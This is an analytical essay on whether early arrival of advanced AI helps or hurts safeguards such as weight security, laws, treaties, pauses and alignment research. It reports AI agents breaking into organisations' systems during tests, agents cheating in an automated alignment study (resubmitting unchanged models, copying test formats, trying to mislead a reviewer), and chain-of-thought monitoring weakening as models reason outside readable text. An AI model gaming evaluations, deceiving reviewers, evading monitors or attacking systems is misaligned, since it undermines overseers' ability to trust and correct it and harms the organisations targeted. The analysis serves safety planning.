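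The estimates can still show how much restraint a short timeline would have to produce. If the chance of avoiding AI takeover were 60% with AI arriving in 2035, to take an illustrative figure, multiplying it by Forethought's 80% would give a 48% chance of avoiding both takeover and extreme concentration. With arrival in 2027, the chance of avoiding takeover would have to rise to about 63% to give the same 48%, or to about 65% with the other contributor's figures. That is a fairly small increase to expect if having few decision-makers and a sense of emergency produced restraint. But Forethought expects AI takeover to be more likely on shorter timelines, and a six-week delay and a voluntary accord are weak evidence for the opposite.

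## Safeguards that need a fixed amount of time

A short AI timeline might make restraint easier to agree on, but it also leaves people fewer years to build other safeguards. The broadest version of this objection is that shortening the timeline makes all of those other safeguards fail at once.

Institutions may not speed up when AI does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that people already need years to understand a new technology and respond to it. Governments in a hurry may also pass rules that are too broad or unenforceable. Safety research could also fall behind, because success in safety is harder to measure than success in improving capabilities. Chan and colleagues don't conclude that faster progress is bad overall, partly because it could also push politicians to act.

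Lead times also add up when one safeguard depends on another. Suppose developing a test takes 6 months, agreeing on a standard for it takes 12, and training auditors to apply it takes another 12. No step takes longer than a year, but audits can't begin for 30 months. If AI automates AI research after 14 months, only the test will be finished.

Extra money may not make up for the lost time. Forethought expects that, on a short timeline, safety work will run short of people before funding, because organisations can't train researchers or start large projects fast enough to spend tens of billions of dollars well.

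Even a finished safeguard may work less well if AI improves very quickly. According to Forethought, the most viable ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and restrain stronger ones. Rapid progress leaves the trusted models further behind the models they have to monitor.

### Lead times compared with two arrival dates

Theft of model weights is one of the few dangers for which people have published lead times. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes almost forty ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, a system at level 1 can resist only amateurs, one at level 3 criminal groups or insiders, and one at level 5 a state that has made it a priority target.

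RAND thought that developers could take most of the urgent steps within about a year if they made them a priority. SecurityWeek reports that the measures needed for the top security level could take five years, partly because they include new hardware for handling encrypted weights. It also quotes RAND's judgement that nobody can currently protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers.

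Later work tries to shorten that wait by starting the slowest parts first. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for level 5, the top level, and aims for 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan these years ahead. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the standard, wants developers to be able to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with the same goal.

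Official guidance is at an earlier stage. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that NIST, the American standards agency, had only an initial draft in August. Even if model weights were secure, the methods behind AI progress could still be stolen. A later RAND report notes that these methods are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

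Tests for dangerous behaviour can be quick to build once somebody has seen the behaviour, but by then it may already have caused harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release checks had found no sign of misalignment this severe. Within a few months, it had added tests aimed at the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

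For laws, the relevant period runs from the first proposal to the date duties apply. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027, 22 months later. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for high-risk uses now start in December 2027, 80 months after the proposal, and in August 2028.

Public defences vary most in how long they take. COVID-19 vaccination was fast. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, Britain approved a vaccine 11 months later, and about half the world's population was fully vaccinated after two years.

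The table assumes that new work starts in January 2027. That leaves 14 months if an automated AI researcher arrives in March 2028, OpenAI's target, and 74 months if one arrives five years later.

| Safeguard | Lead time | Basis | AI automates AI research in March 2028 | AI automates AI research in March 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent steps to secure weights | About a year | RAND | Ready, two months early | Ready |
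| Weights secure against the most capable states, with the slow work under way | Ready in 2028 or 2029 | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Between two months early and 21 months late | Ready |
| The same, from a fresh start | Five years | SecurityWeek | Almost four years late | Ready, 14 months early |
| Test for a failure that people have seen | A few months | Anthropic | Ready | Ready |
| Test for a failure that nobody has seen | Unknown | | Missing unless someone predicts the failure | Missing unless someone predicts the failure |
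| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Date in the law | In force for 14 months | In force |
| Illinois's audits | From 2028 | Date in the law | Barely begun | Established |
| EU high-risk duties | December 2027 and August 2028 | Dates in the law | One set three months old, the other five months late | In force |
| A new law as fast as New York's | 22 months | March 2025 to January 2027 | Eight months late | Ready |
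| A new law as slow as the EU's duties | 80 months | April 2021 to December 2027 | Five and a half years late | Six months late |
| Hospital backups and separate networks | Nine months | Illustrative figure from the section on diffusion | Ready, five months early | Ready |
| Vaccine for a new disease | 11 months to approval, two years to reach half the world | COVID-19 | The clock starts with the outbreak | The clock starts with the outbreak |

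Five more years would determine whether the highest level of weight security, treaty verification, and any law not yet proposed could be in place in time. The technology for treaty verification alone would take one to two years. The extra years also matter for some laws already passed, because in March 2028 one set of the EU's high-risk duties would still be five months away and Illinois's audits would barely have begun. They matter little for New York's law, which would already be in force by then, or for safeguards that take a few months.

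The date a law takes effect is also a poor guide to how much protection it gives. The EU's duties for high-risk AI cover uses such as hiring and medical devices, so they would do little to control automated AI research even once in force.

Extra time helps only if developers and governments use it. RAND published its one-year estimate in 2024, when developers had not yet taken all the urgent steps, and any developer that had started then could have finished in 2025. Lead times can also grow. Legislators postponed the EU duties originally due in August 2026 by 16 months and those due in August 2027 by 12 months. So a developer or government with five extra years may gain less than five years of preparation.

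### When one early arrival disables several safeguards

Suppose five safeguards each fail one time in five, and any one of them is enough to prevent a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, all five fail with a probability of

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or once in 3,125 cases. That would be reassuring, but it holds only if no single event can disable several of them. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, for example, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators.

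Early arrival of advanced AI could have the same effect on weight security, new laws and slow research, because all three would be unfinished when it arrived. In the table below, each safeguard's individual failure rate stays at one in five, and only the share of failures caused by early arrival changes.

| Chance that an early arrival disables all five | Chance that all five fail | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
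| 0% | 0.032% | 1 in 3,125 |
| 1% | 1.03% | 1 in 97 |
| 5% | 5.01% | 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 20% | 20% | 1 in 5 |

Even a 1% chance that a single cause defeats all the safeguards makes total failure 32 times as likely. Studying each safeguard separately would not reveal this, because each would still succeed 80% of the time.

Early arrival can do damage even if it only weakens safeguards. If it raises the failure rate of each of five safeguards from one in five to one in two, and the failures are otherwise independent, the chance that all five fail rises almost 100-fold, from about 0.03% to about 3%.

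The same arithmetic shows the value of a safeguard that still works if AI arrives early. If early arrival disables all five safeguards, nothing is left to prevent a catastrophe. If one of the five still works as well as before, the chance that all five fail drops to 20%. With two it drops to 4%, and with three to 0.8%. Someone choosing a fifth safeguard might therefore do better with a mediocre one that is ready now than with an excellent one that early arrival would disable along with the other four.

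All of this assumes that the safeguards can substitute for one another, which isn't always true. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that when one critical barrier fails, it can allow harm that improvements elsewhere cannot prevent. For example, a company's careful tests and monitoring cannot stop someone from misusing a stolen copy of its model on their own computers. If all five safeguards had to work, the chance of success would be only 33%, even if their failures were independent.

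### Why "every" goes too far

Sienicki and Sienicki also compare the time between important changes to AI systems with the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. If changes come faster than people can do this, the response is always behind. But they point out that this alone doesn't widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can control. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the developer may be able to postpone deployment until the response is ready.

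Suppose a company trains a new model every two months and a full safety review takes six months. Three new models could appear during one review. They may add little danger if they all run on computers with no internet access and can't change any important system, but the delay matters a great deal if each model receives wider permissions than the last.

A widening gap between AI's abilities and people's control over them can also be safe for a while if there was a margin to begin with. Suppose, in invented units, that a company's defences can stop an attacker of strength 100 and its AI is at 60. If the AI gains 4 points a month and the defences gain 2, the margin of 40 lasts 20 months. If the AI gains 8 points a month and the defences still gain 2, the margin lasts less than seven months. A gap that isn't growing can still be unsafe, because it may already be too large. Sienicki and Sienicki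 warn that nobody has a common scale for AI's abilities and people's control over them, so a real assessment has to look at each kind of failure separately.

These points show that shorter timelines don't have to break every safeguard, but they aren't very reassuring about 2028. Postponing deployment works only if a developer is willing to wait, and it doesn't protect anyone from a model that causes harm during training or testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Isolation is also weaker than it looks when the models are good at breaking out.

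In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) treat powerful AI by 2030 as plausible. They therefore want their safety measures to be "anytime", meaning that a developer could apply them quickly if it suddenly needed them. They concentrate on measures that fit easily into current ways of training and running models.

Some of these measures train a model to refuse harmful requests. Others limit the model's access and monitor it constantly, on the assumption that the training has failed and the model may be secretly working against the developer. A developer can have such measures working long before anyone has a theory of how to align superintelligence.

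Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the faster approaches are imperfect, and that some others might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. They also leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work. They assume that AI improves without large jumps as compute and research effort grow, so that developers can find mistaken assumptions one step at a time. They allow that these steps may come very close together, in which case AI would have to do some of the safety work.

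Anytime measures therefore protect well against a surprise in 2028, but they might not last through the takeoff that follows. The SL5 Task Force's six-month target is similarly limited, because a developer can reach level 5 in six months only if someone has already designed the chips, put up the buildings and hired the staff.

### Alignment research that needs years or better models

Alignment research has no agreed lead time, and it contains two kinds of work that respond differently to a shorter timeline.

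Extra staff can't make up for lost years in serial work, where each step depends on the one before. A theory that needs five successive year-long steps, started in January 2027, would be ready in January 2032. That is nearly four years too late if powerful AI arrives in March 2028, but 14 months early if it arrives in March 2033. *Are short timelines actually bad?* also argues that the work people can do before powerful AI exists is usually the work that needs the most serial time. A short timeline therefore removes most of the value of the research that is easiest to start today.

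Empirical work needs capable models. Pachocki gives two examples of alignment research that grew directly out of progress in AI. The first is training models on people's judgements of their answers, which was key to the early AI assistants. The second is monitoring a model's written reasoning, which became possible only after developers had built models that reason in writing. Researchers in 2015 could not have tested this method on such models, even with more time.

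Earlier AI doesn't by itself give empirical researchers more time, just as it gave the hospitals none, because the dangerous models also arrive sooner. It helps empirical work only if it slows the takeoff, as Altman thinks it does. Either way, it leaves less time for serial work.

The two kinds also depend on each other. Alignment researchers want to know how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory of this, and one seems unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI therefore has to rely on testing, which he says is arguably even more important for now than the alignment techniques.

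That testing is necessary because today's techniques are fragile. Developers can reward good behaviour during training, but Pachocki says this works reliably only if the training covers enough situations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face still refrained from manipulating people, but they crossed other limits that their training should have taught them. Developers can also train a model on texts that encourage good behaviour, but enough later training on very hard goals can teach it to adapt its good-sounding reasoning to fit the goal.

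### Whether today's kind of model is unusually safe

Forethought offers an argument for early arrival that doesn't depend on takeoff speed. Today's models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values and makes it relatively easy to train them afterwards to act on those values. An AI that had learned only by playing games like StarCraft would probably be much harder to teach. Developers will probably build superintelligence from today's kind of model if it comes soon, but by 2045 they may have moved on to a kind that is harder to train to act on human values.

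Another advantage is that these models reason in words, so people or other models can read the reasoning and look for bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers from several competing developers, including Pachocki, calls this a unique but imperfect opportunity for AI safety. According to Korbak (2025) in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the method works because today's models have to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems and are bad at leaving information out of it, even when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports the same weakness and calls it reassuring.

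By September 2026 much of that reassurance had gone. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which puts pressure on the reasoning that OpenAI wants to leave alone.
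- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and changing it.
- Models have become much more capable without writing out any reasoning at all.

The last two undermine both of Korbak's reasons. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra, concludes that monitoring the model's reasoning is substantially less effective than it was for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

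A design change may have made this worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which leaves part of its reasoning outside natural language. According to the same commentary, some people read too much into that report. The motive is still worrying, because the technique uses less computing power per request. Other developers will want the same saving, and a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may have to charge more.

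Models' reasoning is therefore becoming less readable as they become more capable, and possibly also because of pressure to cut costs. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and two years later its chief scientist, Pachocki, reported the decline. AI that can automate AI research in 2028 will be more capable than Astra, so even if it arrives that soon, it may lack the readable reasoning that was supposed to make early arrival safer. Pachocki hopes to slow the decline, for example by training monitors that also have access to a model's internal activity.

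The argument from human text holds up better, since developers still begin by training models on human text. But as they add more training on difficult goals, this initial training shapes less of the final model's behaviour.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers have a 40% chance of abandoning today's safer design by 2028 and an 80% chance by 2033, and that abandoning it adds 10 percentage points to the risk of an AI takeover. If advanced AI arrived in 2028 instead of 2033, this would avoid 4 percentage points of risk. Early arrival would be safer overall only if losing five years of preparation added less than 4 points. Forethought calls this argument the most convincing reason to think shorter timelines are safer, but still thinks takeover is less likely on longer timelines, because more people will be working on the problem, they will know more, and takeoff will probably be slower.

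### Whether AI labour can shorten the wait

If AI can do alignment research, safeguards that would take human researchers years could be ready sooner. The best evidence so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026).

The study covered ten known failures, such as deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the research literature. Five more agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then searched in parallel for a way to train the behaviour out of a small open-weight model. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and shared the result with the others.

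The score was the share of the distance to perfect behaviour that a method closed, combined over three to five tests with a geometric mean. If a method closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the distance on three tests, its score would be

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4

whereas an ordinary average would give 0.57. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero, which prevented the agents from doing well on a few tests and ignoring the rest. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities, and banned copying good behaviour from a stronger model. They also kept one test hidden for each failure.

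The agents made progress on all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the distance. The best methods also improved results on the hidden tests and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. On average, the agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

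The comparison with humans is less impressive than it sounds. The people had one attempt and no chance to see a score and revise their idea, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests and refining the promising methods that agents find, and they don't treat it as a direct comparison either.

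Another experiment came closer to what developers would need during takeoff, when weaker models may have to help align stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried over 50 solutions and got the early version to a score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after the full training. The score covers only the same ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

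The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Others copied a test's format into their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the reviewer and the later check for cheating both ran on Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 has a blind spot, all three stages may share it, which would be another common-cause failure.

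Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, make a broader version of this criticism in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Chen and colleagues chose to study failures that tests can measure. No such test exists for the most important decision, whether the next model is safe enough to use, so someone has to judge that from indirect evidence. AI agents could produce a convincing but wrong answer without intending to deceive. Their training rewards work that looks right to people, so the mistakes that remain are the ones people are least likely to catch.

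The agents' studies may also agree because copies of the same model wrote them. If five independent studies each had a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, all five would miss it once in 3,125 cases, but if they shared a blind spot, all five could miss it once in five. In most sciences later work would correct the error, but here a developer might discover it only after deploying a dangerous model.

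Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability once the important failures appear only in tasks that run for days, because agents could then no longer try hundreds of ideas in a weekend. Failures that are new or very rare have no tests to improve against.

AI labour can shorten some parts of the work much more than others. Suppose a research programme would take people 60 months: 30 to devise and program methods, 18 to run experiments and 12 to check the results. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the programme takes 3 + 18 + 12 = 33 months. If AI does it 100 times as fast, the programme still takes more than 30 months. Having AI check the results too would save up to another year, but Bowkis and colleagues trust AI least with that step.

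In Gan's takeoff model, starting takeoff 12 months earlier made it 8.6 months longer. With that much extra time, early arrival would help this programme only if AI could speed up more than about a third of the work. Researchers would lose 12 months of work at human speed, which they could make up in 12 × 33/60 = 6.6 months with AI's help, leaving them two months ahead. If AI could speed up only 12 of the 60 months, the programme would still take 49.2 months. Making up the lost work would then take 9.8 months, leaving them more than a month behind. If early arrival doesn't slow the takeoff, the researchers would lose the 12 months without gaining any extra time during takeoff.

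## Adding up the effects for one plan

A government planner expects AI to automate AI research in March 2033. Developers then commit far more money to data centres than the planner had assumed, so the planner moves the expected date to March 2028. If work on new safeguards starts in January 2027, the time available falls from 74 months to 14.

| Safeguard | Effect of the earlier date | Main reason | What would reverse the effect | Ready by March 2028? |
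|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause among developers | Easier | About five developers have to agree instead of eight | Mergers or rising costs leave fewer developers by 2033 | Yes, if companies volunteer or the government already has the power to order it |
| Verified treaty with China | Easier to agree, harder to finish | China has only about a fifth of America's compute and may have more by 2033 | Verification gets cheaper faster than China catches up | Probably not |
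| Limits on misuse | Harder, above all for biological weapons | Defenders lose five years of preparation | High running costs keep most attackers out in 2028 but not in 2033 | Hospital backups yes, vaccine factories no |
| Binding law | Harder | Most laws take longer than 14 months, even when politicians feel some urgency | An incident pushes through a bill that somebody has already written | Some state laws yes, a new federal law probably not |
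| Weight security | Harder | Secure buildings and chips take years | The slow work finishes early | Urgent steps yes, the top level two months early at best |
| Alignment research | Harder | Work that has to happen in sequence loses 60 months | Takeoff becomes much slower and AI can do much of the research | Nobody knows how long it needs |

The pause among developers gains the most. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of refusing, all five agree 59% of the time and all eight agree 43% of the time. The pause could also be ready in time. IFP thinks the US government may already be able to enforce limits on its own companies by threatening legal action, without any new technology. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require them to slow down with "little setup time". They are probably right about the technology, but the legal authority is less certain. If Congress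 has to pass a new law, and it takes as long as New York's did, the pause would start eight months too late.

Bills already before Congress would save some time. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers report serious incidents within 72 hours, including incidents with models they use only internally. If Congress moved at New York's pace, the act would take effect in May 2028, two months late.

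A law can take effect before its details are settled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks, and that four years later there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident. It raises a similar concern about a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to test models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement's strength would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish testing on time.

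Weight security depends on the government too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that stopping well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help.

Among misuse risks, the lost years matter most in biology. IFP argues that attackers mostly lack information and know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders mostly lack factories and equipment. It recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing wastewater for new pathogens and stockpiling respirators. All three could be much further along after 74 months than after 14.

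### Easier to agree, and still too late

The treaty shows why ease of agreement is a poor guide on its own. Suppose, generously, that Washington and Beijing would sign in January 2027 if they expected AI in 2028, but only in January 2030 if they expected it in 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that the verification technology takes one to two years to build. Suppose also that installing it and training inspectors takes another year.

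| | AI arrives in March 2028 | AI arrives in March 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments sign | January 2027 | January 2030 |
| Verification works | January 2029 to January 2030 | January 2032 to January 2033 |
| Compared with AI's arrival | 10 to 22 months late | 2 to 14 months early |

Urgency brings the signature forward by three years, but AI arrives five years earlier, so the treaty has two fewer years to take effect before then. It might still do some good. If takeoff lasts 18 months and most of the danger comes near the end, verification that begins 10 months after takeoff starts would still be useful, but at 22 months it would miss takeoff altogether.

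The one-to-two-year estimate may be optimistic. IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and that none of the technologies is mature. A reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre closures. IFP therefore wants intelligence agencies to get better at tracking foreign compute on their own, in case governments need a deal before the technology is ready.

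### What a slower takeoff would have to be worth

The planner can weigh these losses against the benefit Altman describes, a slower takeoff. The size of that benefit depends on why AI came early. Gan doesn't calculate the effect of a five-year change, but the takeoff model's equations give rough figures.

In the planner's case, AI arrives early because developers buy the necessary compute early. Takeoff then starts with as much compute as it would have had in 2033. Takeoff is slower only if developers have spent so much of their money that compute grows more slowly afterwards. The last row shows the other extreme, in which better algorithms make AI arrive early and chips arrive on their old schedule.

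| Why AI arrives five years early | Length of takeoff | Months gained | How much more a month during takeoff must be worth than one before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spending, and compute still doubles every six months | 18 months | 0 | No value is high enough |
| More spending, then compute doubles every 12 months | 22.5 months | 4.5 | 13 times |
| More spending, then compute stops growing | 31.7 months | 13.7 | 4.4 times |
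| Better algorithms, with chips on the old schedule | 70.7 months | 52.7 | 1.1 times |

The apparently very good trade in the last row depends on extreme assumptions. AI would have to arrive with about a thousandth of the compute, and the algorithms that made this possible would have to make later research no more efficient. If they made that research 32 times as productive, takeoff would last 18 months again.

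The two middle rows are closer to the planner's case. Someone who thinks a month during takeoff is worth ten times as much as an earlier one would accept the third row and reject the second. That person may be thinking only of alignment research, though, and a treaty that needs another two years of work gains little from 4.5 extra months. Heavy spending also leaves more software improvements undiscovered, which AI researchers could use to shorten the takeoffs in all of the first three rows.

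### Forethought's overall score

Forethought tried to put the effects of different arrival dates on one scale. Its score is roughly the chance of a future close to the best possible one, if AI does not take over. Its two contributors each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them. Each probability assumes that the earlier ones in the list turned out well:

- Nobody gains extreme power, as defined in the estimate of power concentration above.
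- No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great-power war, does lasting damage.
- Enough of the people with power have values that would lead to a very good future if they thought them through carefully.
- People do think them through, and groups with different values manage to make deals. This fails if, for example, people fix their values for good too early, or false but persuasive ideas spread.

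| | First contributor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Second contributor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and deals | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Score that Forethought gives | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
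| Actual product of the four rows | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The second contributor gives much lower scores, mainly because of a stricter view of which values are good enough. Both contributors give 2035 the best score. It is 29% better than 2027 for the first contributor and 54% better for the second, by Forethought's figures.

The first contributor's score for 2045 is wrong. Forethought gives 0.14, but the contributor's four numbers multiply to about 0.157. With the correct product, 2035 is about 75% better than 2045 instead of 93% better, and the order of the three dates stays the same. The second contributor's score for 2045 also has a small discrepancy, which could come from rounding.

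The weakest numbers do most of the work. Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main problem with short timelines, but that row makes 2035 only 5% better than 2027 for the first contributor and 8% better for the second. About 85% of the difference comes from the last two rows, where the first contributor calls the numbers "illegible guesses". (Less extreme concentration of power also affects the row on values, so Forethought's explanation is partly right.)

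Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or estimates made on a different day, could easily put the shortest timeline first. If the first contributor had written 58% instead of 65% for values in 2035, and 47% instead of 55% for reflection and deals, 2027 would have come out very slightly ahead.

The score also leaves out the danger that most of the six safeguards address, because it applies only if AI has not taken over. To compare dates overall, the planner has to multiply each date's score by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Forethought doesn't score 2028 or 2033, but a straight line between its scores for 2027 and 2035 makes 2033 about 18% better than 2028 on the first contributor's numbers and 33% better on the second's. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% when AI arrives in 2033, it would have to be 71% on the first contributor's numbers, or 80% on the second's, for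 arrival in 2028 to be equally good. Forethought expects the chance of avoiding a takeover to be lower on short timelines.

### Errors that change the total

- A planner can count one advantage twice. Less compute overhang is good because it slows takeoff, so someone who has credited the earlier date with 4.5 extra months of takeoff can't add "less overhang" as a further benefit. "Fewer developers" and "fewer decision-makers" are also the same advantage if both only mean that a pause needs five signatures.
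- It is easy to change the baseline midway. Forethought's first contributor puts the chance of Chinese dominance at 10% for 2027 and 50% for 2045. The planner's alternative to 2028 is 2033, so the 30% given for 2035 is the relevant comparison.
- The cause can change midway too. A 70-month takeoff requires better algorithms, while a group of only five developers requires AI to stay expensive. An argument for early arrival that uses both describes a future that probably can't happen.
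- Some people confuse where they can help most with what would be best. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start now may do most good by preparing for short timelines, since there may be more risk for them to remove. A fire brigade does most good in a town with many fires, but it shouldn't start any.

### When a pause fits within a lead

The planner may not be able to change when AI arrives, but a government could still pause afterward. Gan works out when one country can do this without losing its lead, using the earlier scenario in which the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% and a rival needs 12 months to catch up. A regulator also caps the danger in any one month, here at about 5% for the whole industry.

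During the pause, the developer moves its capability researchers' compute to safety research. Afterwards it follows its original schedule, with the usual 5% of compute for safety. The pause has to pass three tests:

1. The danger must have stayed below the ceiling until the pause begins.
2. Keeping the current model in use during the pause must not exceed the ceiling.
3. The pause must last long enough for safety research to keep later models below the ceiling, and it must be no longer than the lead.

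No starting date for the pause passes all three tests. At full speed, the danger exceeds the ceiling from month 13.1, so a pause that starts later than that fails the first test. A pause that starts earlier fails the third, because the developer would need 17.2 months of safety research and has only 12.

The developer can solve this by continuing to do much more safety research after the pause. In the version that loses customers the least value, it puts all its compute into safety for 7.5 months. It then follows the original schedule with 21% of its compute for capability research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. Danger just reaches the ceiling at the end, and the total chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years, but about half of the value over the first two.

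The shortest initial stop that could work is about 4.5 months by Gan's formula, and in that case customers would get nothing until takeoff ended. A country with a lead of less than about 4.5 months could not keep the danger under the ceiling this way.

These results depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can stay within both the ceiling and the 12-month lead. If safety research achieves nothing, cutting capability research to 7.7% of compute throughout takeoff raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model.

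Pausing early is usually better, as in the earlier pause example, and even a short pause with intensive safety research adds danger if it starts in month 16.7 or later. Waiting can help if better models make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. If productivity triples during takeoff and early findings lose half their value, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Even then, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% with an immediate pause to 27%.

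### Whether an advantage is a reason to hurry

The earlier date's one clear advantage in the planner's table is that fewer developers have to agree to a pause. This advantage would justify speeding AI up only if it outweighed the damage to the other safeguards and there were no less harmful way to get it. Less harmful ways probably exist. Without speeding AI up, a government could allow two developers to merge, pay for verification research or help developers protect their methods from theft.

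Hurrying is also harder to undo than waiting, because a government can't get back the year of preparation it skipped. If it waits a year, it can still speed up afterwards, though it may have lost some of its lead.

The best argument for hurrying depends on that lead. If the United States reaches takeoff in 2028 with a 12-month lead, it can stop for 7.5 months to do safety research and still finish first. It would lose that option if China could catch up in less than 4.5 months by 2033. Early arrival would also mean fewer years in which AI can help with a biological attack but can't yet prevent one, and today's kind of model may be easier to align than whatever replaces it. On this view, AI should arrive early and then slow down, which is close to what Altman wrote in 2023.

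Even Forethought's numbers could give this answer. If better safeguards halved the risk of an American coup, and the arrival date didn't affect people's values or how well they reflect on them, 2027 would be about 5% better than 2035 by the first contributor's estimates.

The argument is coherent, but it depends on the leader using its lead to stop. Anthropic's delay in late 2026 was about six weeks, and no law would have required its rivals to do the same. A country that hurried to build a lead would probably struggle to give up seven months of it. The lead may also last longer than the argument requires. By Gan's formula, a China that was 6.5 months behind and had as much compute as the United States would still take 4.7 months to catch up. That is just enough for the shortest pause, although copying American methods would shorten that time.

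### Pacing that depends on what happens

The planner's date could easily be wrong again, so the most useful plans work for both 2028 and 2033. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. IFP applies a similar idea to automated AI research in response to the employees' open letter on pacing, which over 1,300 people signed in July 2026.

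The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed. Under IFP's conditional version, CAISI would consult companies and outside experts and set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, or researching safety and society's defences. IFP doesn't think automation has gone far enough to justify this yet.

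IFP wants policies that target only serious and irreversible harm, that cost little or bring other benefits if the danger turns out to be small, and that don't penalise the more cautious companies and countries. A planner could begin work on such policies in January 2027 without knowing which date is right.

The proposal is much vaguer about what happens at the threshold. IFP leaves the numbers to CAISI, and crossing a threshold would only lead the government to consider moving resources. That response could be too slow in Gan's scenario, where the danger passes 5% a month when AI is about a third of the way through the capability range. Less than four months later, even a pause with intensive safety research makes things worse. Congress's slow response to the Hugging Face attack suggests that four months might not be enough time to act.

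The effect of a pause also depends on how the freed compute is used. By Gan's equations, a month of pause at the start of takeoff removes more than four times as much danger if the freed compute goes to safety research as if all compute goes to customers. That comparison covers only loss of control, so it leaves out what customers might do to strengthen their own defences. But if the danger of losing control triggered the threshold, most of the compute should go to safety research, and the government should decide in advance who can order the move.
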